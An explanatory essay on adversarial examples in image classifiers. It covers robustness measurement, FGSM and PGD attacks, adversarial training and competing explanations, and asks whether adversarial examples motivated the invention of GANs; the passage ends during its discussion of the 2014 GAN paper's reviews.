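# Adversarial examples and generative modelling: whether fooled classifiers are a reason to model the data

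## Classifiers, generative models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a different answer. One diagnosis is that ordinary classifiers learn only to tell categories apart, and nothing about what the data look like. On that view, the remedy is a generative model, which models the distribution the data come from. According to a popular account, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014 as the answer to fooled classifiers.

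If classifiers are easily fooled, is that a reason to model the data, and were GANs invented for that reason? These are separate questions. GANs might have had some other origin even if generative modelling helps, or the popular history might be right even if generative modelling is a poor remedy. Answering the first question also requires a measure of robustness that weak tests cannot inflate, which has proved harder to build than one might expect.

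### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 784 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has larger photographs and many more classes.

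Take a classifier that only has to tell 3s from 7s. It computes one score for each class. In the simplest version, which Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, use to introduce the subject, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

s₃ = w₃ · x + b₃ and s₇ = w₇ · x + b₇

A deep network puts many layers in place of the weighted sum but still ends with one score per class. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

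p(3 | x) = exp(s₃) / (exp(s₃) + exp(s₇))

Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give a probability of about 0.88 for "3" and 0.12 for "7".

The cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how wrong a model is during training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the image really is a 3, the loss here is about 0.13, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it.

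The same calculus works with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to move. It then yields 784 slopes, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. This list is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and most attacks start from it. For the linear classifier it takes one line. As Zhang and colleagues show, the slope of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives, for an image whose right label is 3,

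gradient = p(7 | x) × (w₇ − w₃)

Brightening a pixel raises the loss if w₇ is larger than w₃ at that pixel, and darkening it raises the loss if w₃ is larger. A deep network has no formula this short, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss.

### Two ways to tell a 3 from a 7

The classifier above is a discriminative model. It learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x, and nothing about how likely the image is. A generative approach learns what 3s look like and what 7s look like, as two distributions p(x | 3) and p(x | 7), together with how common each digit is, p(3) and p(7). Bayes' rule turns these into a label:

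p(3 | x) = p(x | 3) p(3) / p(x), where p(x) = p(x | 3) p(3) + p(x | 7) p(7)

A classifier built this way is a generative classifier. Suppose it gives a scrawl a probability of 8 × 10⁻²⁴⁰ among 3s and 2 × 10⁻²⁴⁰ among 7s. These probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible images. If the two digits are equally common, the rule gives an 80% chance that the scrawl is a 3. If 7s were four times as common as 3s, the chance would be 50%.

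If the input is instead a picture of a shoe, the figures might be 8 × 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. The probability of a 3 is still 80%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two figures. But p(x) is 660 orders of magnitude lower than for the previous picture, and a program could refuse to answer for that reason. A purely discriminative model that reported 0.8 for both pictures would not provide p(x).

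Much of the appeal of generative modelling as a defence comes from an assumption researchers often make, that natural images occupy only a small region of the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. If an attacker's change pushes an image off the manifold, a good model of p(x) might detect the change, or even move the image back.

The hope depends on the densities being accurate, which is hard to achieve. The simplest generative classifier, naive Bayes, treats every pixel as independent of the others once the class is known. Dive into Deep Learning's *Naive Bayes* describes this assumption as obviously false for images. In a real 3, a dark pixel makes its neighbours more likely to be dark. Better models exist, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that a learned p(x | y) is accurate on inputs unlike the training data, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

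### Kinds of generative model

All generative models describe the data distribution in some sense, but they differ in what a user can obtain from them. For applying Bayes' rule, this matters more than how good their images look.

Autoregressive models and normalising flows both give an exact density. Autoregressive models factor the probability of an image into a product, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with a single network supplying every factor. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) explains the drawback, which is that sampling has to go in order because each value depends on those before it. Normalising flows pass simple random noise through an invertible function and track how much the function stretches or squeezes space at each point.

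A variational autoencoder generates an image by drawing a short random code and passing it through a neural network, the decoder. Sampling is easy, but the density of a given image is an average over every code that might have produced it, which generally can't be computed exactly for a neural decoder. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-density, and users get this bound instead of the exact value.

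A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real images in increasing amounts. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In Chen's account, the network is in effect learning the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, which is the direction in pixel space in which an image becomes more probable. Diffusion models give samples directly and, like variational autoencoders, a lower bound on the log-density.

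Energy-based models assign each image x a number, its energy E(x), and set p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z would require integrating over all possible images, so its value is unknown in practice. The relative probability of two images under the same model can still be computed, because Z cancels. It does not cancel between a model of 3s and a separately trained model of 7s, which makes Bayes' rule hard to apply. Sampling is also slow, because it starts from some image and takes many small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time.

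A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Chen calls the generator's distribution implicit, meaning that one can sample from it but usually cannot evaluate its density at a given point. A GAN trained on 3s can therefore produce new 3s, but it usually cannot supply the p(x | 3) needed for Bayes' rule. If GANs make classifiers more robust, they must do so another way, perhaps by supplying extra training images or by replacing a suspect image with the nearest one the generator can make. Given the popular account, it is also odd that the discriminator is itself a discriminative model. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generative Adversarial Networks* presents GANs as a way of using discriminative models to get good generative ones.

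### Norms and budgets

Calling a classifier robust means little without specifying what it is robust to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual definition. An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is a point x + δ that the classifier does not label y, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε. The perturbation budget ε and the norm used to measure δ are both part of any robustness claim.

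The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and an L2 limit lets the attacker make a few large changes instead of many tiny ones.

The customary budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted these values. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale, or about 3% of the range. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of a little over two steps in every one of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, or a change of half the range in a single value. On MNIST, researchers have usually allowed an L∞ change of 0.3, which is plainly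 visible but leaves the digit legible.

That last case shows that the budgets are meant to define a set of changes that should not alter the true label. Making the changes invisible is only one way to ensure this. The budgets also don't cover everything an attacker might do. For example, rotating a picture slightly can produce a large L2 change without altering its content. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small perturbations within these budgets as necessary but not sufficient.

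### Attacks and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged.

Nobody can check every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. This means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 400 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack might make it mislabel another 200, so 50% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. How close the bound is depends on the effort and skill of whoever ran the attack.

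This biases defenders' results in a way that is easy to miss. An author who tests a new defence with a weak attack will report a high robustness score in good faith.

Researchers therefore insist on testing against strong attackers. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, whereas a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Even a white-box test can overestimate robustness, because some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier more robust. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying them. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow, though harmful perturbations may be as common as before. Researchers can address this with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Against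 rounding, an attacker might compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

Adaptive attacks take time and ingenuity, and two people testing the same defence may get different answers. AutoAttack is the standard compromise, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a white-box search that takes repeated steps along the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss, stays within the budget and adjusts its own step size;
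- the same search with a different loss, based on the gaps between scores, which does not change when someone rescales all the scores;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method.

Each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on the AutoAttack suite. For each model, it lists ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and, where someone has found a stronger attack, the lower accuracy under that attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a later benchmark that adds non-robust models for comparison, still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

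AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced to 7.4%. The warning sign was that Square Attack, a black-box attack, had beaten the white-box attacks, which should not happen when the gradients are informative. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks.

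From the start, the leaderboard also excluded classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers that use randomness when they answer, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, on the ground that no standard test was reliable for them. The last two exclusions matter a good deal for generative defences. Purification passes an input through a generative model to remove a perturbation before classifying it, and often involves random noise or a search for the closest image that the generator can produce. For such methods, AutoAttack alone provides little evidence of robustness, and a claimed robust accuracy is only about as reliable as the adaptive attack used to measure it.

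### Measured and certified results

A certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. The share of test images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no future attack within that budget can push accuracy below it. But the proofs are conservative. If a classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 30% and a measured one of 50%, the true figure could be anywhere between. Croce and colleagues warn that certified bounds often fall far short, especially when the classifier was not trained with certification in mind.

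One widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each and takes the most common answer. That answer is guaranteed not to change within a certain radius of the input. As Zhao points out, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes this vote, but does not cover the original network used on its own.

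## How a small perturbation changes a classifier's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a change that was too small to alter the object but still changed the network's answer. One would expect a network that recognises objects well to ignore such changes.

### Searching for the smallest change

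The search starts from an image x that the network f labels correctly, and a wrong label l. The aim is to find the shortest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values. The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every altered pixel between black and white. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, partly because "the network answers l" is a yes-or-no condition with no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum inside the same box:

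c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss term pulls the image towards the wrong label l, the other term keeps the change r short, and the constant c sets the balance between them. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, minimises the objective for different values of c to find a short r that still produces l. Because a deep network's loss is not convex, the r it finds may be longer than the shortest possible one.

They ran this search on small fully connected networks for MNIST and on AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They also tried QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained on some ten million unlabelled YouTube images, with a car detector added on top. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale. For AlexNet it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two steps out of 255. The paper shows a random selection of altered images, all of which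 AlexNet classified as "ostrich".

The MNIST models needed larger changes. Two networks with hidden layers, each wrong on about 1.6% of test digits, fell to zero accuracy at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. A plain linear classifier fell to zero at 0.062, so the weakness does not depend on depth. Strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but that version misclassified a fifth of unaltered digits. Among the accurate models, the hardest to fool used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and its accuracy fell to zero at 0.086.

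Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of their adversarial perturbations. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none of the adversarial digits correctly, though they looked almost unchanged.

The paper also bounds how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which bounds the amplification across the whole network, is roughly 800,000. A small product would have guaranteed that tiny changes stay tiny, but this large one is only weak evidence of instability, since a real perturbation need not reach the bound at every layer.

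### Examples that fool other networks

To test whether each network has its own random flaws, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Then they altered test digits until A misclassified all of them, and tested B and C on the altered digits.

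| Change to the test digits | Error of B (same half) | Error of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, transfer to a network with different training data is slight, at 5.9% against 2.4% for noise. This is unsurprising, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses A's boundary, and C's boundary is in a slightly different place. The enlarged perturbations transfer much more, at 43% against 2.7% for noise, and are the main evidence that the two networks go wrong in similar directions despite sharing no training images.

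Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might form "pockets" of very low probability. A test set would almost never contain one, yet there would be one near every image, much as there are rational numbers near every real number.

### Many small changes, one large one

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause that appears even in a linear classifier and requires neither pockets nor a complicated decision boundary.

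Take the classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its probability for "3" depends only on the gap between the two scores, s = s₃ − s₇, which is itself a weighted sum, s = w · x + b, with w = w₃ − w₇. If an attacker adds η to the image, the score changes by w · η. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most harmful choice lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one:

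η = −ε sign(w), which gives w · η = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = −εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, while the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

Suppose all 784 weights have size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.1. Each pixel moves the score by 0.005, but together they move it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If an image has a score of 2, which the classifier calls a 3 with 88% probability, its score drops to −1.92 and the probability of a 3 falls to 13%.

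If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the individual changes are as large as before, but most of their effects cancel. The score typically shifts by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which moves the probability by a percentage point or two. Changing the answer would take a shift of more than 2, about fourteen times the typical one, and the chance of that is below 10⁻⁴⁰. The noise has to be chosen to change the answer, so the common remark that "a little noise" fools neural networks is misleading.

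When the weights are equal in size, the chosen perturbation has √n times the effect of the random one, or 28 times for MNIST and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. For example, a black pixel can't get any darker. If these limits ruled out half of the attacker's changes, the shift would be 1.96 and the probability of a 3 would fall to about 51%.

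The example also shows that a classifier can be robust to random noise but not to an attacker. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses "probabilistic robustness" for the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation fails to fool a model. On this image, the linear classifier's probabilistic robustness against ±0.1 noise is practically 100%, even though a perturbation within the same limit fools it. Testing with random noise therefore reveals almost nothing about what an attacker could do.

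### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near a given image one can approximate its loss J by a straight line whose slopes are the input gradient:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ

The reasoning for the linear classifier then carries over, with the gradient in place of the weights. To raise the loss as much as possible within an L∞ budget, move every pixel by ε in the direction its slope indicates:

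η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image, whereas the earlier search had to run an optimisation for each one. For the two-class linear classifier, it gives exactly the worst perturbation within the size limit ε. For a deep network, it relies on the linear approximation staying accurate over a distance of ε, which it may not. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to hold because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

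With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the perturbation raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method takes less computation than the one Szegedy and colleagues used, but its perturbations are about four times as large.

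### The case against overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined their outputs. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one of the twelve networks. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of adversarial examples, because each network would then have its own accidental errors, and averaging several networks should remove most of them.

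Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if wrong labels were spread evenly. The linear account predicts this agreement, assuming each network partly resembles a linear classifier fitted to the same data. An RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, should agree less. It chose the same label as the maxout network in 54.3% of cases when both were wrong, which is still well above chance. They attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and conceded that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

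Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea of isolated pockets. When they moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Success depends on the direction of the change, and many directions work if they have enough in common with the gradient. The same linearity explains confident answers to meaningless noise. They also tried a generatively trained model, which was vulnerable too.

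### Training against the attack

A cheap attack makes it practical to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with their slow optimiser and reported a small gain in ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of two:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ))

The second image is new at every step because it depends on the network's current weights. On MNIST, the maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its best version also did better on ordinary digits. When it misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which fits with the idea that random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

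The 17.9% is an error rate under one single-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead from the property they wanted. A robust classifier should have a low loss under the worst perturbation in the budget, so training should look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it:

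xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL) )

Here α is the step size and Π moves the point to the nearest one within the budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different local maxima with nearly equal losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, though a rare, far worse perturbation could still exist.

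Each training step then updates the weights using the perturbed images that PGD found. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. The networks also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tried, 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. It also took several times as much computation, because each update on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir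 still define adversarial training by the min-max formula in September 2026.

These results also show the limits of the linear account. If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget, one step would be as effective as twenty. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient. With large ε, networks trained only on FGSM examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness to PGD. Linearity explains why small changes can add up, but it only approximates their worst-case effect.

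### Patterns that predict the label

The linear account does not explain why training produces such weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights respond to real patterns in images, which people do not notice but which predict the label, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has done the worst:

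useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong one. Suppose the strength of a faint pattern averages +0.1 in 3s and −0.1 in 7s, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each. A classifier using only that pattern would identify about 98% of these digits correctly. But an attacker who can lower its strength by 0.2 can make a typical 3 match a typical 7 on this feature, while a person still sees a 3.

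Their main test was to train a network on images that look mislabelled. They took, say, a picture of a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network answered "cat", and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set with randomly chosen target labels, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on unmodified images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the new network scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If adversarial perturbations were quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, it scored 87.9% against 96.6%.

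The perturbations may also have strengthened some visible features of the new class. Gabriel Goh, in a response that Ilyas and colleagues cite, estimated that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment gives every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled as cats. A network that learned to use only visible features would then call dogs cats in the test and score close to zero. The new networks reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

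The account also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same faint patterns should be fooled by the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images from one source network. The better an architecture then did on the ordinary test set, the more often the source network's adversarial examples fooled a copy of that architecture trained in the ordinary way.

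This account is discouraging for generative modelling, because non-robust features belong to the data distribution and an accurate generative model would reproduce them. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the simple case of a generative classifier for two Gaussian classes. Even when the classifier has learned both distributions perfectly, it is vulnerable if the data vary little in some direction that separates the classes. Robust training makes it act as though the data varied more in such directions, so it matches the true distribution less closely.

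The experiments show that some adversarial perturbations carry real information about the label but, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, not that all of them do. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduces the name "adversarial bugs" for such cases, which come from blind spots in one set of weights.

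### Crowded representations

Researchers have not agreed on why a small perturbation can change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause inside the network. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can store many more features along directions that are nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition. Each active feature interferes slightly with the others, and on ordinary inputs the interference is small enough for the network to suppress.

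An attacker can slightly activate many features that all overlap with the same target. Their contributions add up, much as the pixel changes do in the linear account, and this can repeat at every layer. If this is right, networks with more superposition should be easier to fool, and adversarial training should reduce superposition.

Gorton and Lewis tested both predictions in a toy network trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Making features rarer caused the network to represent more of them, and it generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped at the point where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and of the two networks they compared in detail, the robust one had about half the interference.

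The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet control how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations with a small number of active features. On ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, but the activations might instead vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

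They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. The FGSM result fits their account poorly, since FGSM works well on ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit the accumulated interference better than FGSM's single step. They regard superposition as at least one cause and possibly the main one, but say their experiments cannot determine how much it contributes.

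### The size of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole set of inputs that a network accepts for a class. For "cat", this is every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. They sampled the set by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the probability passed that threshold. From many such samples they computed the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the samples spread in:

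d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in k directions, d is k.

The dimension d is about 10 for the natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for all the images that an ordinary network assigns to that class. Most of these images look like noise. The pattern is similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The sets of images it matched to real descriptions were no larger than the set it matched to a string of random letters.

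If a network's accepted set extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to any given image, so a small change to the image should be enough to move it into the set. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that more robust networks would have accepted sets that are lower-dimensional and lie further from a random starting point. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most robust network's accepted sets had a dimension of about 250, far above that of natural images.

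Of the recent accounts, this one comes closest to the diagnosis that classifiers lack a model of what their data look like, and it would lead quite directly to a remedy that kept networks from accepting unnatural images. But its measurements of dimension and distance are less independent than they appear. Each search starts from random pixels, which already vary in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a small step, the samples stay close to their starting points and inherit that spread. The high dimension may therefore partly reflect the same fragility as the short distance.

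Salvatore and colleagues also give a geometric argument that models the accepted set as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, has a squared length of at most 3, so high dimension in the toy model does not by itself put an adversarial example within that budget. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink its accepted sets. The correlation therefore does not show whether shrinking the sets would make a network robust, or whether they shrink because adversarial training has already made it robust.

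## Whether adversarial examples were the reason for GANs

Tutorials and course handouts repeat the popular account that fooled classifiers led to GANs. The confusion behind it is about as old as GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues), the paper that introduced GANs, remarks that people had sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. The remark appears in the version published in the proceedings of NIPS, a machine-learning conference held in December 2014, and is the earliest trace of the account in the papers. It shows that people were mixing up the two ideas, but not that anyone yet claimed one had led to the other.

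People who repeat the account could mean that adversarial examples were the motive for inventing GANs, that they influenced the work in some way, or only that they are, in hindsight, a good reason to use GANs. The documents from 2014 are strong evidence about the motive and weaker evidence about influence. They cannot show whether GANs make classifiers harder to fool, which has to be tested by experiment.

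### The preprint of June 2014

Goodfellow was one of seven co-authors on the December 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, so he knew about them some six months before the first GAN paper. This makes the popular account plausible, but it also means that a lack of knowledge cannot explain why the GAN paper leaves them out.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) released the preprint of *Generative Adversarial Nets* in June. They began by saying that deep learning's most striking successes had come from discriminative models, while deep generative models had made less impact. They gave two reasons for this. Training a generative model by maximum likelihood involved probability calculations that nobody could do exactly, and generative models had trouble using the piecewise linear units that had worked very well in classifiers. They offered GANs as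 a way around both difficulties.

Maximum likelihood means adjusting a model so that the training data become as probable as possible. For an energy-based model, with p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, the log-probability of a training image is −E(x) − log Z. Its slope with respect to a weight θ is

−dE(x)/dθ + average of dE(x′)/dθ

where the average runs over images x′ drawn from the model itself. Every update therefore needs samples from the current model, and the models of the time produced them slowly, through a long series of small random changes called a Markov chain.

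In practice the chain often got stuck. In slides for a NIPS workshop later that year, Goodfellow explained this problem in Boltzmann machines, a family of energy-based models with hidden units. The weights grow during training, and the probability concentrates in narrow peaks. The chain then seldom moves from one peak to another, so successive updates rely on similar samples and learning can diverge.

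The difficulty with piecewise linear units also comes from repetition. A rectifier, the most common such unit, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. In a model that generates images by feeding its output back into itself, a signal that grows by 10% on each pass is 117 times as large after 50 passes. A GAN's generator needs no such loop because it turns random numbers into an image in a single pass.

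The wish to use piecewise linear units such as maxout fits poorly with the popular account that adversarial examples motivated GANs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy would soon attribute adversarial examples to near-linearity, and the deep network they fooled with FGSM used maxout units, as the GAN discriminator had. Nobody had proposed the linear explanation when the GAN paper appeared in June 2014, but Goodfellow already knew that ordinary classifiers could be fooled, so it would have been odd to build a remedy around one.

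The experiments in the preprint did not test robustness either, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported no classification accuracy on clean or altered images. They trained GANs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a database of faces, and printed samples for readers to judge. They also estimated how probable real test images were under the generator. Because a GAN provides no density, they placed a small Gaussian around each generated sample and measured the log-density of the test images under the resulting mixture. On MNIST the average was 225, against 214 for the best of three earlier models. On faces it was 2,057, below the 2,110 of a stacked autoencoder.

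Goodfellow and colleagues described the advantages of GANs as "primarily computational". Their only suggestion about classifiers, in a list of future work, was that features from the discriminator might help when labelled examples are scarce. Their preprint never mentions adversarial examples and does not cite the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

An omission is often weak evidence, and Goodfellow later recalled that the group wrote this paper in about two weeks. They could easily have overlooked a related paper in that time, but they are much less likely to have forgotten to mention the problem they were trying to solve, particularly when one of them had helped to discover it.

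### The reviews and the proceedings version

The NIPS reviews of *Generative Adversarial Nets* and the authors' reply are public. None of the three reviewers mentioned adversarial examples. One described the paper as a framework for training a generative model by backpropagation and without sampling, and as a step towards fast generative models.

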